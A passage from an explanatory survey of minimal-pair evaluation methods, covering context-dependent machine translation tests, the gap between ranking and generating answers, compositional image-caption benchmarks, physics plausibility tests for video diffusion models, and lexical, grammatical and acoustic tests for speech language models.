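Measuring how often the distilled systems drop a clause would require counting omissions in their own output. Even their score of 86.3% does not mean that they would drop one in one translation out of seven. A stronger ensemble scored 87.1% on omitted clauses and at least 99.8% on the other seven kinds of error. Vamvas and Sennrich conclude that strong systems still leave clauses out, which agrees with earlier studies of omission.

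### Letting the system translate

A tester can avoid this problem by having the system translate and checking the result. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, did this with existing sets of pairs. Their program passes a translation if it contains the expected word and none of the words from the foils.

Two of their English-German systems differed only in where their training documents came from. System A trained on whole documents from both translations collected from the web and German texts machine-translated into English. System B trained on whole documents only from the machine-translated texts, and on the web translations as single sentences.

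| Test on ContraPro | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the given translations | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| Writing the right pronoun | 47.8% | 70.5% |
| Writing it after the human translator's opening words | 72.2% | 71.1% |

The two systems look equal when they rank translations but differ by 23 points when they write them. The rows are not exactly comparable, because the ranking scores cover the whole set and the writing scores cover only sentences where the pronoun's noun appears in an earlier sentence. System A mostly wrote *es*. It produced the right pronoun 94.3% of the time when that was *es*, 29.9% when it was *sie* and 20.7% when it was *er*. For System B, the figures were 88.8%, 64.7% and 58.8%.

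The last row suggests the cause. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt gave both systems the human German text up to the word before the pronoun and let them continue, and the gap disappeared. System A can choose the right pronoun in a translation that someone else began, but often fails in its own. A minimal-pair test also supplies the text before the pronoun, so it could not detect this weakness. They note that web documents may contain machine translations, which might teach a system to ignore earlier sentences.

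Wicks and Post (2023), in *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, built a tool for this kind of check. The tool, ctxPro, searches translated texts in seven languages paired with English for sentences that a system can translate correctly only with context. Besides pronouns, it covers polite and familiar forms of "you", nouns whose ending depends on a missing verb, and verbs that English leaves out. For example, "I can't lose my voice. You won't" ends in Polish with *Nie stracisz*, "You won't lose", so the system has to recover "lose" from the first sentence. A translation passes if the expected word appears anywhere in it.

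Giving the commercial translator DeepL up to five sentences of context raised its accuracy in German from 48.1% to 73.3% on pronouns, from 7.8% to 40.0% on left-out verbs and from 44.0% to 53.6% on forms of "you". COMET rose from 0.23 to 0.31 on the pronoun sentences but stayed at 0.32 on the "you" sentences, probably because it treats polite and familiar forms as near-synonyms.

### What the word check misses

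A word check can reject a good translation. In one ContraPro example, "it" refers to a statue, and the expected pronoun is *sie* because *Statue* is feminine. A system that translated "statue" as the neuter *Standbild* would correctly write *es* but fail the check. When Post and Junczys-Dowmunt tested ambiguous German nouns, their systems scored 97% to 98% when ranking English translations and 71% to 78% when a word check graded the translations they wrote. Some of that gap must come from the check rejecting acceptable synonyms.

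The check can also pass a bad translation, since the expected pronoun may refer to something else or the rest of the sentence may be wrong. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt therefore treat only large differences as meaningful. *A baseline revisited* (2022) instead used human judges to assess the pronouns in translations of 250 ContraPro sentences, because the findings on distilled systems had cast doubt on the ranking scores.

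Faulty test items are a further source of error. Wicks and Post read 100 of ctxPro's English-French pronoun examples and found 92 correct, three doubtful and five wrong. Using stricter rules, they also rejected 5,997 of ContraPro's 12,000 examples, including over three quarters of those that require *es*. In many of these, such as "It was your duty", the pronoun refers to no noun, so a system needs no context to translate it correctly.

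Researchers now use such checks to guide training. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Train*, gave a 7-billion-parameter language model more training examples of German pronouns that depend on context. Its ctxPro accuracy on those pronouns rose 7.6 points from 63.6%, but accuracy rose only 0.6 points on German forms of "you" and 1.0 on left-out verbs.

### Turning ctxPro back into pairs

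Researchers studying a model's internals want a score that responds to each small intervention, which makes checking generated text less convenient. In September 2026, Maka and colleagues therefore turned ctxPro into a ranking test for their work on attention heads. They replaced the expected word in each reference with words from other examples of the same kind, choosing common words more often because this made the test harder.

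The replacement words in the foils may not fit the sentence. For instance, a verb taken from another example may be in the wrong person, so a model can reject it without using the context. To compensate, the test uses four foils per example for pronouns, five for forms of "you" and for noun endings, and eight for left-out verbs, which lowers chance accuracy to between one in five and one in nine.

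Oddly, EuroLLM with 9 billion parameters scored 58.1% on left-out verbs in German, while the version with 1.7 billion scored 88.0%. The larger model trailed by 22 to 30 points on these verbs in all four languages tested, although it did slightly better on the German and French pronoun sets, which have carefully matched foils. It may be worse at recovering verbs, or it may only be bad at ranking translations against randomly chosen foils. Having both models translate the same sentences would help to settle this.

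### Choosing and writing on the same items since 2025

Psychologists who study language treat understanding and producing it as related but separate abilities, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) points out that most tests of language models cover only their ability to judge text. *RankAlign* (2025) calls the mismatch between producing and judging answers the generator-validator gap. It measures the gap by correlating how likely a model is to produce an answer, such as "mammal" for a poodle, with how likely it is to confirm that answer when asked. The correlation covers many candidate answers, so disagreements about the less likely ones count too.

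Some recent studies test whether a model prefers the right output and whether it produces it, using the same material for both. Ataee and colleagues did this with DiscEvalMT, but their general metrics cannot show whether a model wrote the pronoun it had preferred.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) comes closer. Each of its 1,227 items has a user's lasting preference, a request and two situations, and the preference should shape the answer in only one of them. In one item, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user's wristband has enough credit for hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but only enough for coffee from an urn in the second. Eight models from 2026 chose among the same four replies in both situations, and then wrote their own. The models were prompted to choose a reply, rather than scored on the probability they gave each one.

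Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times in the coffee example, but when it wrote its own answer to the second situation, it told the user to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop. This was typical of the models, which used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of the generated pairs. When Lu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the same model had chosen correctly both times, the range was 71.8% to 92.2%. Choosing the right answer therefore barely predicted writing one. A stricter prompt cut Claude Opus 5's wrong choices from 11.5% to 3.6% but affected its written answers less. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model graded the written answers, and some people might defend the advice about the urn.

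The distinction between preferring an output and producing it can also affect claims about what a model knows. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as who heads a company, for which a model may have learned both an old and a new answer. They compared the mean log-probabilities of the two names. Where a model favoured the old name but had evidently learned the new one, adding a date to the question put the new name ahead in 61% to 81% of cases. They conclude that the model has the newer fact but ranks it lower.

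To count as known, a name needed a mean log-probability of at least −3 per token, equivalent to about 5% per token. A four-token name could meet that standard with a total probability of e⁻¹², about six in a million. Such a name can outrank its rival even though the model would almost never write it.

### Likely output or robustness

Vamvas and Sennrich recommend choosing a test according to what the tester wants to learn. Pairs built from machine text are suited to predicting a system's usual output. These pairs are easy to make for translation. For chatbots, Vamvas and Sennrich suggest translating human text into another language and back to give it machine wording. Checking text that the system itself writes is more direct, but it requires an answer that a program or a person can recognise, and the differences being measured must be large enough to outweigh errors in the checking.

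Pairs built from human text measure robustness, or how well a system handles text it would not write itself. That matters when a client's glossary dictates certain words, or when a translator types the start of a sentence and the system completes it. For those uses, the distilled systems' 78.3% on *un-* is reason for caution, although it overstates how often they would drop the prefix in their own translations. Vamvas and Sennrich likewise interpret grammar tests with random or nonsensical sentences as evidence of how a model handles improbable input, not of what it tends to say.

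## Images and video: who did what to what, and whether physics holds

A photograph of a dog chasing a cat contains the same animals as one of a cat chasing a dog. Minimal pairs can test whether a model tells the two apart or only recognizes a dog and a cat. In video, similar pairs test whether a model rates possible events as more likely than impossible ones, such as a dropped ball bouncing higher than where it started.

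### How a dual encoder scores a match

CLIP is a dual encoder, which means that two separate networks turn the image and the caption into vectors of the same length. The score for caption c and image i is their cosine similarity:

s(c, i) = (c · i) / (|c| × |i|)

The dot product c · i multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the results. Dividing that sum by both vectors' lengths gives a number between −1 and 1. Neither network receives the other's input, so a search engine can compute and store the vectors for all its photographs once, then compare each new query with them. Each image vector must therefore already encode anything a later caption might mention.

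Delisle and Perona give the example of "a red tin next to a blue bottle" and "a blue tin next to a red bottle". If the text network simply added up one vector each for "red", "tin", "blue" and "bottle", both captions would have the same vector, and so the same score with every image. Researchers call connecting each property to the right object binding.

An encoder that doesn't bind colours to objects can still do well at ordinary search. CLIP is trained to score a photograph's own caption above the captions of other photographs. Few of those other captions mention both a tin and a bottle, let alone in the same two colours, so recognising the objects and colours is usually enough.

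### Winoground

Thrush and colleagues applied the two-by-two design to image-caption matching in 2022 with Winoground, a set of 400 items. The two captions in each item contain the same words in a different order, so a model can't match them to the images by spotting objects. Linguistics experts searched Getty Images for a photograph to fit each caption. Results are usually reported as group scores, which count an item only if the model picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. The chance level is 16.7%.

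Researchers still use Winoground, for example in *BEiTScore* (2026), which presents a metric for image captions. Dual encoders have improved little on Winoground. Delisle and Perona tested 22 of them, and none scored reliably above chance. The early CLIP B/32 model scored 7.5%, and the best newer encoder scored 15.2%.

These failures are hard to interpret because the two photographs in an item usually show different scenes, which may differ in layout, style and background as well as in who does what. A 2022 analysis also found that some items are hard for other reasons, such as ambiguous pictures or hard-to-see details.

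### CompoSET: one edit to a fixed scene

Delisle and Perona built CompoSET (October 2026) to remove those differences. The two images in each of its 1,776 items show the same generated scene and differ by a single edit. The scenes are also more crowded. A detection program found an average of 20.7 objects per CompoSET scene and 5.1 per Winoground photograph.

The table gives results for four of the 22 dual encoders. NegCLIP is CLIP fine-tuned on captions with swapped phrases. DreamLIP was trained on detailed captions generated by another model, and SigLIP-2 is a newer encoder. SugarCrepe has no second image, so its figures are contrastive accuracy. The figures for the other benchmarks are group scores.

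| Model | CompoSET | Winoground | BiVLC | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| CLIP B/32 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 47.2% | 78.6% |
| NegCLIP | 7.0% | 8.0% | 55.3% | 83.4% |
| DreamLIP | 13.7% | 11.5% | 53.9% | 81.5% |
| SigLIP-2 (largest version) | 13.9% | 15.2% | 49.5% | 84.3% |

No encoder reached chance on CompoSET. Items from the same scene are not independent, so Delisle and Perona resampled whole scenes to calculate the uncertainty. This widened the intervals by 27% to 71%, but the highest upper limit was still only 15.6%.

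They conclude that much of the apparent progress on older tests comes from how those tests were built. Large differences between the images can't be the whole explanation, because Winoground and BiVLC both have them and the encoders fail only on Winoground. The captions probably matter too. BiVLC extends older sets of edited captions, in which the wrong caption often names something that isn't in the photograph. An encoder can notice that without linking attributes and roles to the right objects.

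CompoSET can test this explanation because it has two kinds of edit. A modification changes one property of one thing. A swap exchanges a property between two things, so both captions contain the same words. The table shows group scores for CLIP B/32 and for the best of 14 encoders on each kind of edit.

| Edit | CLIP B/32 | Best of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| One object's colour | 20.4% | 52.4% |
| What someone is doing | 7.9% | 48.8% |
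| One object's material | 1.7% | 16.4% |
| Two objects' colours swapped | 2.2% | 18.6% |
| Two objects' materials swapped | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| One object's position | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Two people's or animals' roles swapped | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Every encoder scored 16 to 36 points higher when the edit changed one object's colour than when it swapped two colours. Encoders can evidently detect that a colour is present without recording which object has it. DreamLIP, a partial exception, scored 18.6% on swapped colours, while the other 21 scored 5.8% or less, so its detailed training captions may help with binding colours to objects. The row on roles is the least certain because only 45 items have scenes with two suitable participants.

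### What a score below chance means

Delisle and Perona interpret the very low scores on swaps as a systematic preference for the wrong arrangement. Their analysis of What's Up, a set of pictures of two objects in different positions, suggests a different explanation. CLIP B/32 chose the right caption for 92.2% of the pictures in which one object was on the other, but for only 22.3% of those in which it was under the other. The figures were 90.7% for "left of" and 11.2% for "right of", and 80.4% for "in front of" and 10.8% for "behind".

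A model that ignored the pictures and always chose "left of" would score 100% when that was correct and 0% when it wasn't. For any model that ignores the pictures, the two scores add up to 100%. CLIP's add up to 114.5%, 101.9% and 91.2%, so it uses the pictures very little and mostly favours one word. This preference lowers its group score on What's Up to 1.2%.

A low group score can therefore hide a weak ability. A tester can remove fixed preferences by adding the two matching scores and subtracting the two mismatched ones:

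difference = s(c₁, i₁) + s(c₂, i₂) − s(c₁, i₂) − s(c₂, i₁)

A general preference for caption c₁ raises s(c₁, i₁) and s(c₁, i₂) equally, so it cancels out of the difference. A general preference for one image cancels in the same way. The difference is positive if the model connects the change in the caption with the change in the image. A model that guessed would get a positive difference half the time. For vectors of length one, the difference equals (c₁ − c₂) · (i₁ − i₂), the dot product of the two changes.

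The formula also shows why small edits are hard for a dual encoder. In CLIP, the two images of a CompoSET item have an average similarity of 0.986, compared with 0.609 for images of unrelated scenes. The vector i₁ − i₂ is therefore only about a fifth as long for an edit as for two unrelated scenes, and even a slight preference for one caption can outweigh the difference between the images. Some encoders do better than chance in one direction. The largest SigLIP-2 picked the right image for both captions in 29.6% of items, against a chance level of 25%, but the right caption for both images in only 24.5%.

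Longer captions also make the edit a smaller share of the text. Each CompoSET edit has a short caption (a median of 4 tokens, such as "a red metal tin") and a long one (25 tokens) that also describes the scene. The edited words are the same in both, but they make up 38% of the tokens in the short captions and 9% in the long ones. The largest SigLIP-2 scored 14.6% with short captions and 12.4% with long ones, while DreamLIP's score hardly changed.

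Training on edited captions helped a little with edited images. NegCLIP scored 7.0%, while CLIP B/32, which Gandhi and colleagues describe as the model it builds on, scored 4.4%. Delisle and Perona conclude that such training does not help, because another CLIP model scored 7.8%, but that model has a different design and different training data.

### Models that process image and text together

Generative vision-language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude, can relate each word to parts of the image because a single model processes both. They are slower for search because each image-caption pair needs its own run. The results for dual encoders do not apply to them, and Delisle and Perona tested six generative models separately on 200 CompoSET items.

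They scored the three open models by the mean log-probability of each caption given the image. They prompted the three commercial models with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

| Model | Method | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Log-probability | 5.0% | 11.0% | 2.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Log-probability | 30.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
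| Qwen2-VL | Log-probability | 36.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompt | 64.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prompt | 46.5% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt | 71.5% | 47.0% | 42.5% |

Qwen2-VL's score of 0.5% is weak evidence about its vision. The test compares the probability of one caption given two different images, and an image can raise the probability of both captions for reasons unrelated to the edit. When this effect is larger than the effect of the edit, both captions are more probable given the same image, and the model fails the item. LLaVA-1.6 fails in the same way.

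Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about three times as high as the best dual encoder, with a margin of error of seven points. The chance level is also lower for the prompted models, because they answer four separate questions per item and four independent guesses would all be right only 6% of the time (1 in 16). The other two commercial models, at 12% and 13%, therefore did better than guessing. None of the three was its developer's strongest model in October 2026, so the best current models may well do better.

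Gandhi and colleagues compared 15 models, four of them generative, on a test in which only the caption changes. They first tested single facts, such as "There is a dark brown sofa", against a foil with one changed word, then made the same change inside a full caption. CLIP B/32 got 69.5% of the single facts right and lost 2.3% of that accuracy in full captions. CE-CLIP, a version trained on harder foils, raised SugarCrepe accuracy from 81% to 87% and got 72.6% of the single facts right, but it lost 3.7% in full captions. Some of its gain on SugarCrepe therefore came from recognizing individual things better rather than combining them better.

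The four generative models, which included Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, recognized many more single facts, and their accuracy dropped less in full captions, though it still fell as captions grew longer. In all the model families, accuracy on objects fell mainly with the number of other objects in the caption, and accuracy on properties fell mainly with the number of other properties.

A model's score can depend heavily on the form of the question. *MiSCHiEF* (Banerjee, Madi and colleagues, 2026) has 190 items about safety and 279 about culture, each with two images and two captions. In one safety item, a woman plugs either a lamp or a fork into an outlet. GPT-4o picked the right image for a single caption in about 93% of items in each set, but when it had to match both images to both captions, it succeeded in only about 57%.

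Banerjee and colleagues compare GPT-4o's 57% with a chance level of 25%. But if each caption goes with a different image, there are only two ways to match them, so guessing would succeed half the time, and GPT-4o did little better than that. It must be able to tell the images apart, because it chose the right one 93% of the time. The difficulty seems to be handling four items in one prompt.

### LikePhys: possible and impossible clips

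Most video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a clip remains, so they don't produce a sequence of tokens whose probabilities a tester could combine into a score.

*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) compares the errors that video diffusion models make when removing noise from paired short clips, rendered with the 3D program Blender. One clip obeys physics and the other has a single violation, while the camera, lighting, textures and shapes stay the same. The pairs cover 12 scenarios involving solid objects, cloth, fluids and shadows. In the impossible versions of a falling ball, for example, the ball bounces too high, passes through the floor or jumps to another height.

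To score a clip x, the program mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ × x + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

Here aₜ sets the noise level, from a nearly intact clip when it is close to 1 to almost pure noise when it is close to 0. The model predicts the noise in xₜ, and the denoising loss L(x) is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Yuan and colleagues average this loss over ten evenly spaced noise levels. Both clips in a pair get the same noise, so neither can score better just because its noise was easier to predict.

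A model should have a lower loss on the possible clip. Each scenario has R = 10 variations with different shapes, textures or surroundings. If variation r contains Mᵣ possible clips and Nᵣ impossible ones, the error rate is

error = (1/R) Σᵣ (1 / (Mᵣ Nᵣ)) Σⱼ Σₖ 1[ L(possibleⱼ) ≥ L(impossibleₖ) ]

The bracket equals 1 if the possible clip's loss is at least as high as the impossible clip's, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a variation has one possible clip with a loss of 0.20 and five impossible clips with losses of 0.21, 0.19, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.25. Two of the five have a lower loss than the possible clip, so the error is 40%. Guessing gives an error of 50%. Contrastive accuracy is 100% minus the error.

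Yuan and colleagues tested 12 open models. Average error ranged from 60.8% for AnimateDiff, an early model, to 43.6% for Hunyuan T2V. Seven models were below 50%, though two of those by less than two points and one by exactly two. Larger models and models that process more frames at once generally made fewer errors. The averages hide large differences between scenarios:

| Model | Pendulum | Cube hitting stacked balls | Waving cloth | River | Orbiting shadow | Average of all 12 |
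|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 51.7% | 61.1% | 78.6% | 44.0% | 71.7% | 60.8% |
| Mochi | 65.0% | 84.4% | 82.9% | 44.0% | 58.3% | 51.9% |
| Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 13.3% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% | 43.8% |
| Hunyuan T2V | 21.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 68.0% | 38.3% | 43.6% |

Wan 2.1 and Hunyuan T2V have almost the same average, but Hunyuan T2V made more than twice as many errors on waving cloth. The set has 650 pairs, so the margin of error is about four points even if the pairs are independent. The best four models, at 43.6% to 44.7%, are therefore effectively tied.

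A model that knew nothing about physics should be wrong about half the time, so error rates above 80% need an explanation. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events may be visually simpler. Some of their impossible videos show cloth that freezes in places, and still cloth may be easier to predict than rippling cloth. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that predict missing parts of a video. In one pair, three such models had a larger error on the possible clip, perhaps because an object moved only in that clip. Matching the camera, lighting and shapes does not guarantee that two clips are equally easy to predict.

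The models' ranking also depends on the test. Yuan and colleagues applied the same method to nine of the models using IntPhys, an older set of simulated clips in which objects vanish, change shape or jump. Hunyuan T2V was again the best, with an error of 30.5%. But AnimateDiff, the worst on the LikePhys clips, came third with 43.9%, and Wan 2.1 was close to last with 50.8%.

### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher probability

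Yuan and colleagues treat a lower denoising loss as equivalent to a higher probability. The mathematics supports something weaker. A suitably weighted version of the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of a clip, apart from a constant:

−log P(x) ≤ L(x) + constant

The loss therefore equals the negative log-probability plus a gap that is never negative, again apart from the constant. Comparing two clips' losses gives the same answer as comparing their probabilities only if the gaps are similar, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose the possible clip has a negative log-probability of 100 and a gap of 5, and the impossible clip has 102 and a gap of 1. The possible clip is about seven times as probable, but its loss is higher, at 105 against 103, so the test records an error.

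The loss in LikePhys also departs from the bound by averaging ten noise levels equally, whereas the bound gives each level its own weight. The test uses guidance as well, which combines the model's predictions with and without the text prompt, so the result is no longer the prediction of a single probability model. Varying the guidance strength and prompt wording made little difference to the error rates, which suggests that these choices matter less in practice than in theory.

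The case for the loss is therefore mainly empirical. Yuan and colleagues had every model generate 120 clips of the same scenarios, and people rated how well each clip obeyed physics from 1 to 5. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with the ranking by error rate, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The correlation between the two rankings was 0.44, so they agreed on about 72% of the pairs of models. VideoPhy, a program trained to judge the physics of generated clips, reached 0.39. The 12 models form only 66 pairs, so the lead over VideoPhy comes from about two of them. The error rate had almost no correlation (−0.05) with an automatic visual quality score, which estimates how attractive people would find the clips. Across models, preferring possible clips and producing plausible ones go together to some degree, but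 these results don't show that a model that passes the pendulum pairs will draw pendulums correctly.

The method needs access to the noise predictions, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as Google's Veo. Yuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to monitor training.

### Telling the clips apart without physics

A high score on these clips would not prove that a model understands physics either. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) separated the possible from the impossible clips in the LikePhys pairs using networks trained only on still images. It turned each frame into a vector and measured how smoothly the vectors changed from one frame to the next, for instance how sharply their path turned. It counted the clip with the less regular path as the impossible one.

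Four such networks got between 77.6% and 80.8% of the pairs right, compared with 39% to 56% for the 12 video models. Internò and colleagues chose the layer and the measure for each network on other LikePhys clips, which helps the networks' scores, and they do not claim that the networks represent physics. Many of the violations are abrupt. For example, all 12 scenarios include clips with frames in the wrong order. The smoothness measure works as a blind baseline for physics, so future scores on LikePhys should be compared with its 80% as well as with the 50% expected by chance.

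The same measure did much worse on IntPhys 2, a 2025 set with 506 pairs of more realistic clips, where the networks scored between 58.8% and 61.7%. IntPhys 2 groups its clips in fours, in which the same event is possible with one arrangement of the scene and impossible with another, so a model can't pass by recognizing that some kinds of movement look odd. The best earlier result on this set was 57.5%, from V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from video, and people scored 96.4%.

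### Newer video models

*Proprio* (2026) has the closest test of a newer generator, Wan 2.2, the successor to Wan 2.1. The researchers took 45 filmed scenes and had a fast version of Wan 2.2 generate a similar clip of each with an obvious physical error. The model's own loss was lower for the real clip in 37 of the 45 pairs (82%, with an interval of roughly 69% to 91%). Filmed and generated clips differ in more than physics, so these pairs are much less controlled than those in LikePhys, and the 82% can't be compared with the 56% that Wan 2.1 achieved on rendered clips.

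These models still often generate implausible output. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) rated clips for physical plausibility from 1 to 4. When the starting picture showed the relevant physical property, Wan 2.2 averaged 1.83 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano averaged 2.20. When only the text stated the property, the averages were 1.53 and 2.07, but with 30 scenarios per model, the drop could be due to chance.

Video models may also contain information about physics that their losses do not reflect. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three diffusion models backwards, from a finished clip to the noise that would have produced it, and recorded the models' internal numbers. They trained simple classifiers on these numbers to recognize impossible clips from IntPhys and a similar dataset. For the smallest version of Wan, the classifiers averaged 81% on clips judged individually.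 The loss of the larger version of Wan 2.1 did not distinguish between the clips in the IntPhys pairs at all.

Esmati and colleagues also applied the classifiers to the compressed clips that the models take as input, and accuracy was 50%, so the signal arises inside the network. It could still reflect smoothness of movement, which the classifiers would learn if it separated the training clips. It is also unclear how much the models use the information when they generate clips, because disturbing the layers where the classifiers were most accurate did not do the most damage to the output.

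Others have used such signals to choose between generated clips. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, trained a small classifier on a model's internal numbers and used it to drop weak candidates while the model was still generating them. With one model, this worked as well as finishing four clips and keeping the best, and took 37% less time. Internò and colleagues had the model MAGI-1 generate 16 continuations of each filmed scene and kept the one with the smoothest path of vectors. Its score for matching what really happened rose from 50.0% to 64.5%. Always picking the best of the 16 would have given 72.9%, so better ranking alone could not have raised the score above that.

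## Words, grammar and voice in speech language models

Speech is continuous, like video, but most speech language models first convert it into a sequence of units from a fixed list. They can then score a recording much as a text language model scores a sentence, so testers can give them minimal pairs of recordings.

### From sound waves to units

A digital recording stores the strength of the sound wave thousands of times a second, often 16,000. Neighbouring values are so similar that predicting them one by one would teach a model little about language. *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (Hopton, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution. An encoder, a network already trained on speech, turns each short stretch of sound into a vector. A clustering algorithm then sorts the vectors into groups, and each stretch is represented by its group's number, called a unit.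 GSLM, a speech language model from 2021, uses 200 groups and one unit for every 20 milliseconds. A Transformer learns to predict each unit from the earlier ones, so it can assign a log-probability to any recording.

Such units mostly capture what somebody said and lose much of how it sounded. A model that should also reproduce the voice needs finer units. *Llama-Mimi* (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2025) uses Mimi, a program that compresses and restores sound. Mimi divides speech into 12.5 frames a second and describes each frame with several units, each from a list of 2,048. The first unit mainly captures the content, and each further unit adds detail the earlier ones missed, such as the speaker's voice. Researchers call the content units semantic tokens and the detail units acoustic tokens.

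Acoustic tokens turn recordings into very long sequences. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained a family of models called SODA with eight tokens per frame, so one second of speech takes 100 tokens, while its transcript takes about four.

### Three tests

sWUGGY tests whether a model knows the words of a language. Each pair contains a real word and an invented one that sounds as if it could be real, such as "brick" and "blick". A model that has never seen text can pass only by learning which sequences of sounds recur in speech.

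sBLIMP is the spoken counterpart of BLiMP. A speech synthesiser reads out pairs such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat", and the model should find the grammatical recording more probable.

SALMon tests whether a model is sensitive to how a recording sounds. In its consistency tasks, both recordings contain the same words, but something changes partway through the foil, such as the speaker or the echo of the room. In its alignment tasks, the sound has to fit the words. For example, one recording of "I am sad" might have a sad tone and the other a cheerful one. Chance is 50% on all three tests.

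The table shows models from 2025 and 2026, with TWIST from 2023 for comparison. *Flow-SLM* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2025) and *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) introduced the models of the same names.

| Model | Year | What the model predicts | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | SALMon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST 7B | 2023 | Semantic tokens | 73.9% | 59.0% | 61.6% |
| Flow-SLM 1B | 2025 | Semantic tokens and continuous acoustic detail | 69.8% | 60.0% | – |
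| Llama-Mimi 1.3B | 2025 | Semantic and acoustic tokens | 68.7% | 54.3% | 73.6% |
| SODA 4B | 2026 | Semantic and acoustic tokens, and text | 61.8% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| GSLM2 6.5B | 2026 | Six parallel streams of semantic tokens | 80.7% | 72.9% | – |

### Grammar lags behind words

Every model in the table does better on words than on grammar. SODA 4B can also score text, and it reached 74.8% on words and 71.3% on grammar in the written versions of the two tests, so its near-chance score on spoken grammar comes from how it handles speech.

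Acoustic tokens are part of the problem. Manakul and colleagues trained one version of SODA on semantic tokens alone and another on semantic and acoustic tokens, with the same amount of computation. Adding the acoustic tokens raised SALMon from 67.3% to 70.1%, but lowered sWUGGY from 72.1% to 59.0% and sBLIMP from 58.6% to 50.9%. Sugiura and colleagues suspect that acoustic tokens make the language harder to learn because they lengthen the sequences. When they gave semantic tokens 100 times the weight of acoustic tokens in training, sBLIMP rose by only about one point, while accuracy on changes of speaker fell from 85.0% to 71.5%.

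GSLM2 takes semantic tokens from six layers of its encoder, because different layers capture different information about sounds and words. It has no acoustic tokens. The largest version was trained on six million hours of conversation. Higuchi and colleagues estimate that it would need about 100 times as much data to match a language model trained on transcripts of the same speech, and that a model using the older kind of unit would need about 10,000 times as much.

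On sBLIMP, a smaller GSLM2 seems to match a text model of the same size, with 71.8% against 71.5%, but Higuchi and colleagues found a reason to doubt this result. They transcribed the sBLIMP recordings with Whisper, a speech recognition program, and a text model got 71.0% of the pairs right on the transcripts, compared with 66.8% on the original sentences. Transcription cannot add grammatical information, so the recordings must have contained other clues. In some foils, the word "WHO" was in capitals and the synthesiser had spelled it out letter by letter, so a model can reject the recording because it sounds odd.

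Other tests show a much larger gap. Higuchi and colleagues built a spoken version of LongTail-Swap, which pairs "The strategist analyzes" with "The strategists analyzes", and "The strategists analyze" with "The strategist analyze", so a general preference for singular or plural nouns does not help. On these agreement pairs, GSLM2 scored 69.9% and the text model 85.4%. The gap was only three points when both models had a hundredth of the training data, though the test items also changed with the amount of data. On French agreement, models trained on 6,000 hours of speech scored 69.4%, while those trained on its transcripts scored 95.0%.

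### Hearing a change of voice, but not a wrong tone

SALMon's overall score also combines abilities of very different strength. Sugiura and colleagues list the results by task:

| Task | TWIST 1.3B | Flow-SLM 1B | Llama-Mimi 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker throughout | 69.0% | 76.0% | 85.0% |
| Same gender throughout | 69.5% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Same emotion throughout | 61.5% | 62.5% | 79.0% |
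| Same background noise throughout | 60.5% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| Same room throughout | 59.0% | 73.0% | 92.0% |
| Tone fits the words | 53.0% | 55.0% | 48.5% |
| Background fits the words | 56.5% | 53.0% | 53.5% |

Llama-Mimi's 73.6% in the earlier table is its average over seven tasks. It averages 82.6% on the five consistency tasks and 51.0% on the two alignment tasks. No model Sugiura and colleagues compared scored above 55.0% on tone alignment or 59.5% on background alignment. The individual task scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 pairs per task and a margin of error of about seven points, so most of the alignment scores could be due to chance.

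A model can detect a change of speaker by comparing the sound with what came just before, but to detect a wrong tone it has to connect the sound with the meaning of the words. Making models larger may not be enough to solve this. SODA's overall SALMon score was 70.0% with 135 million parameters and 70.4% with 4 billion. ContraProST tests a related ability in speech translation.

### Models without a probability for everything they produce

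Flow-SLM first predicts semantic tokens, then generates the acoustic detail as continuous vectors, using a method related to diffusion that doesn't give an explicit probability. Chou and colleagues therefore scored the model on SALMon using the semantic tokens alone, and they warn that the result may understate its ability to model sound.

The comparison by Sugiura and colleagues fits that warning. They had models continue three-second recordings and measured how similar the new voice was to the original. Flow-SLM (0.331) and Llama-Mimi (0.346) scored nearly the same, far above TWIST (0.110). Yet Flow-SLM scored nine points lower than Llama-Mimi on speaker consistency and 19 points lower on room consistency. Much of Flow-SLM's ability to keep a voice lies in the step that the test leaves out.

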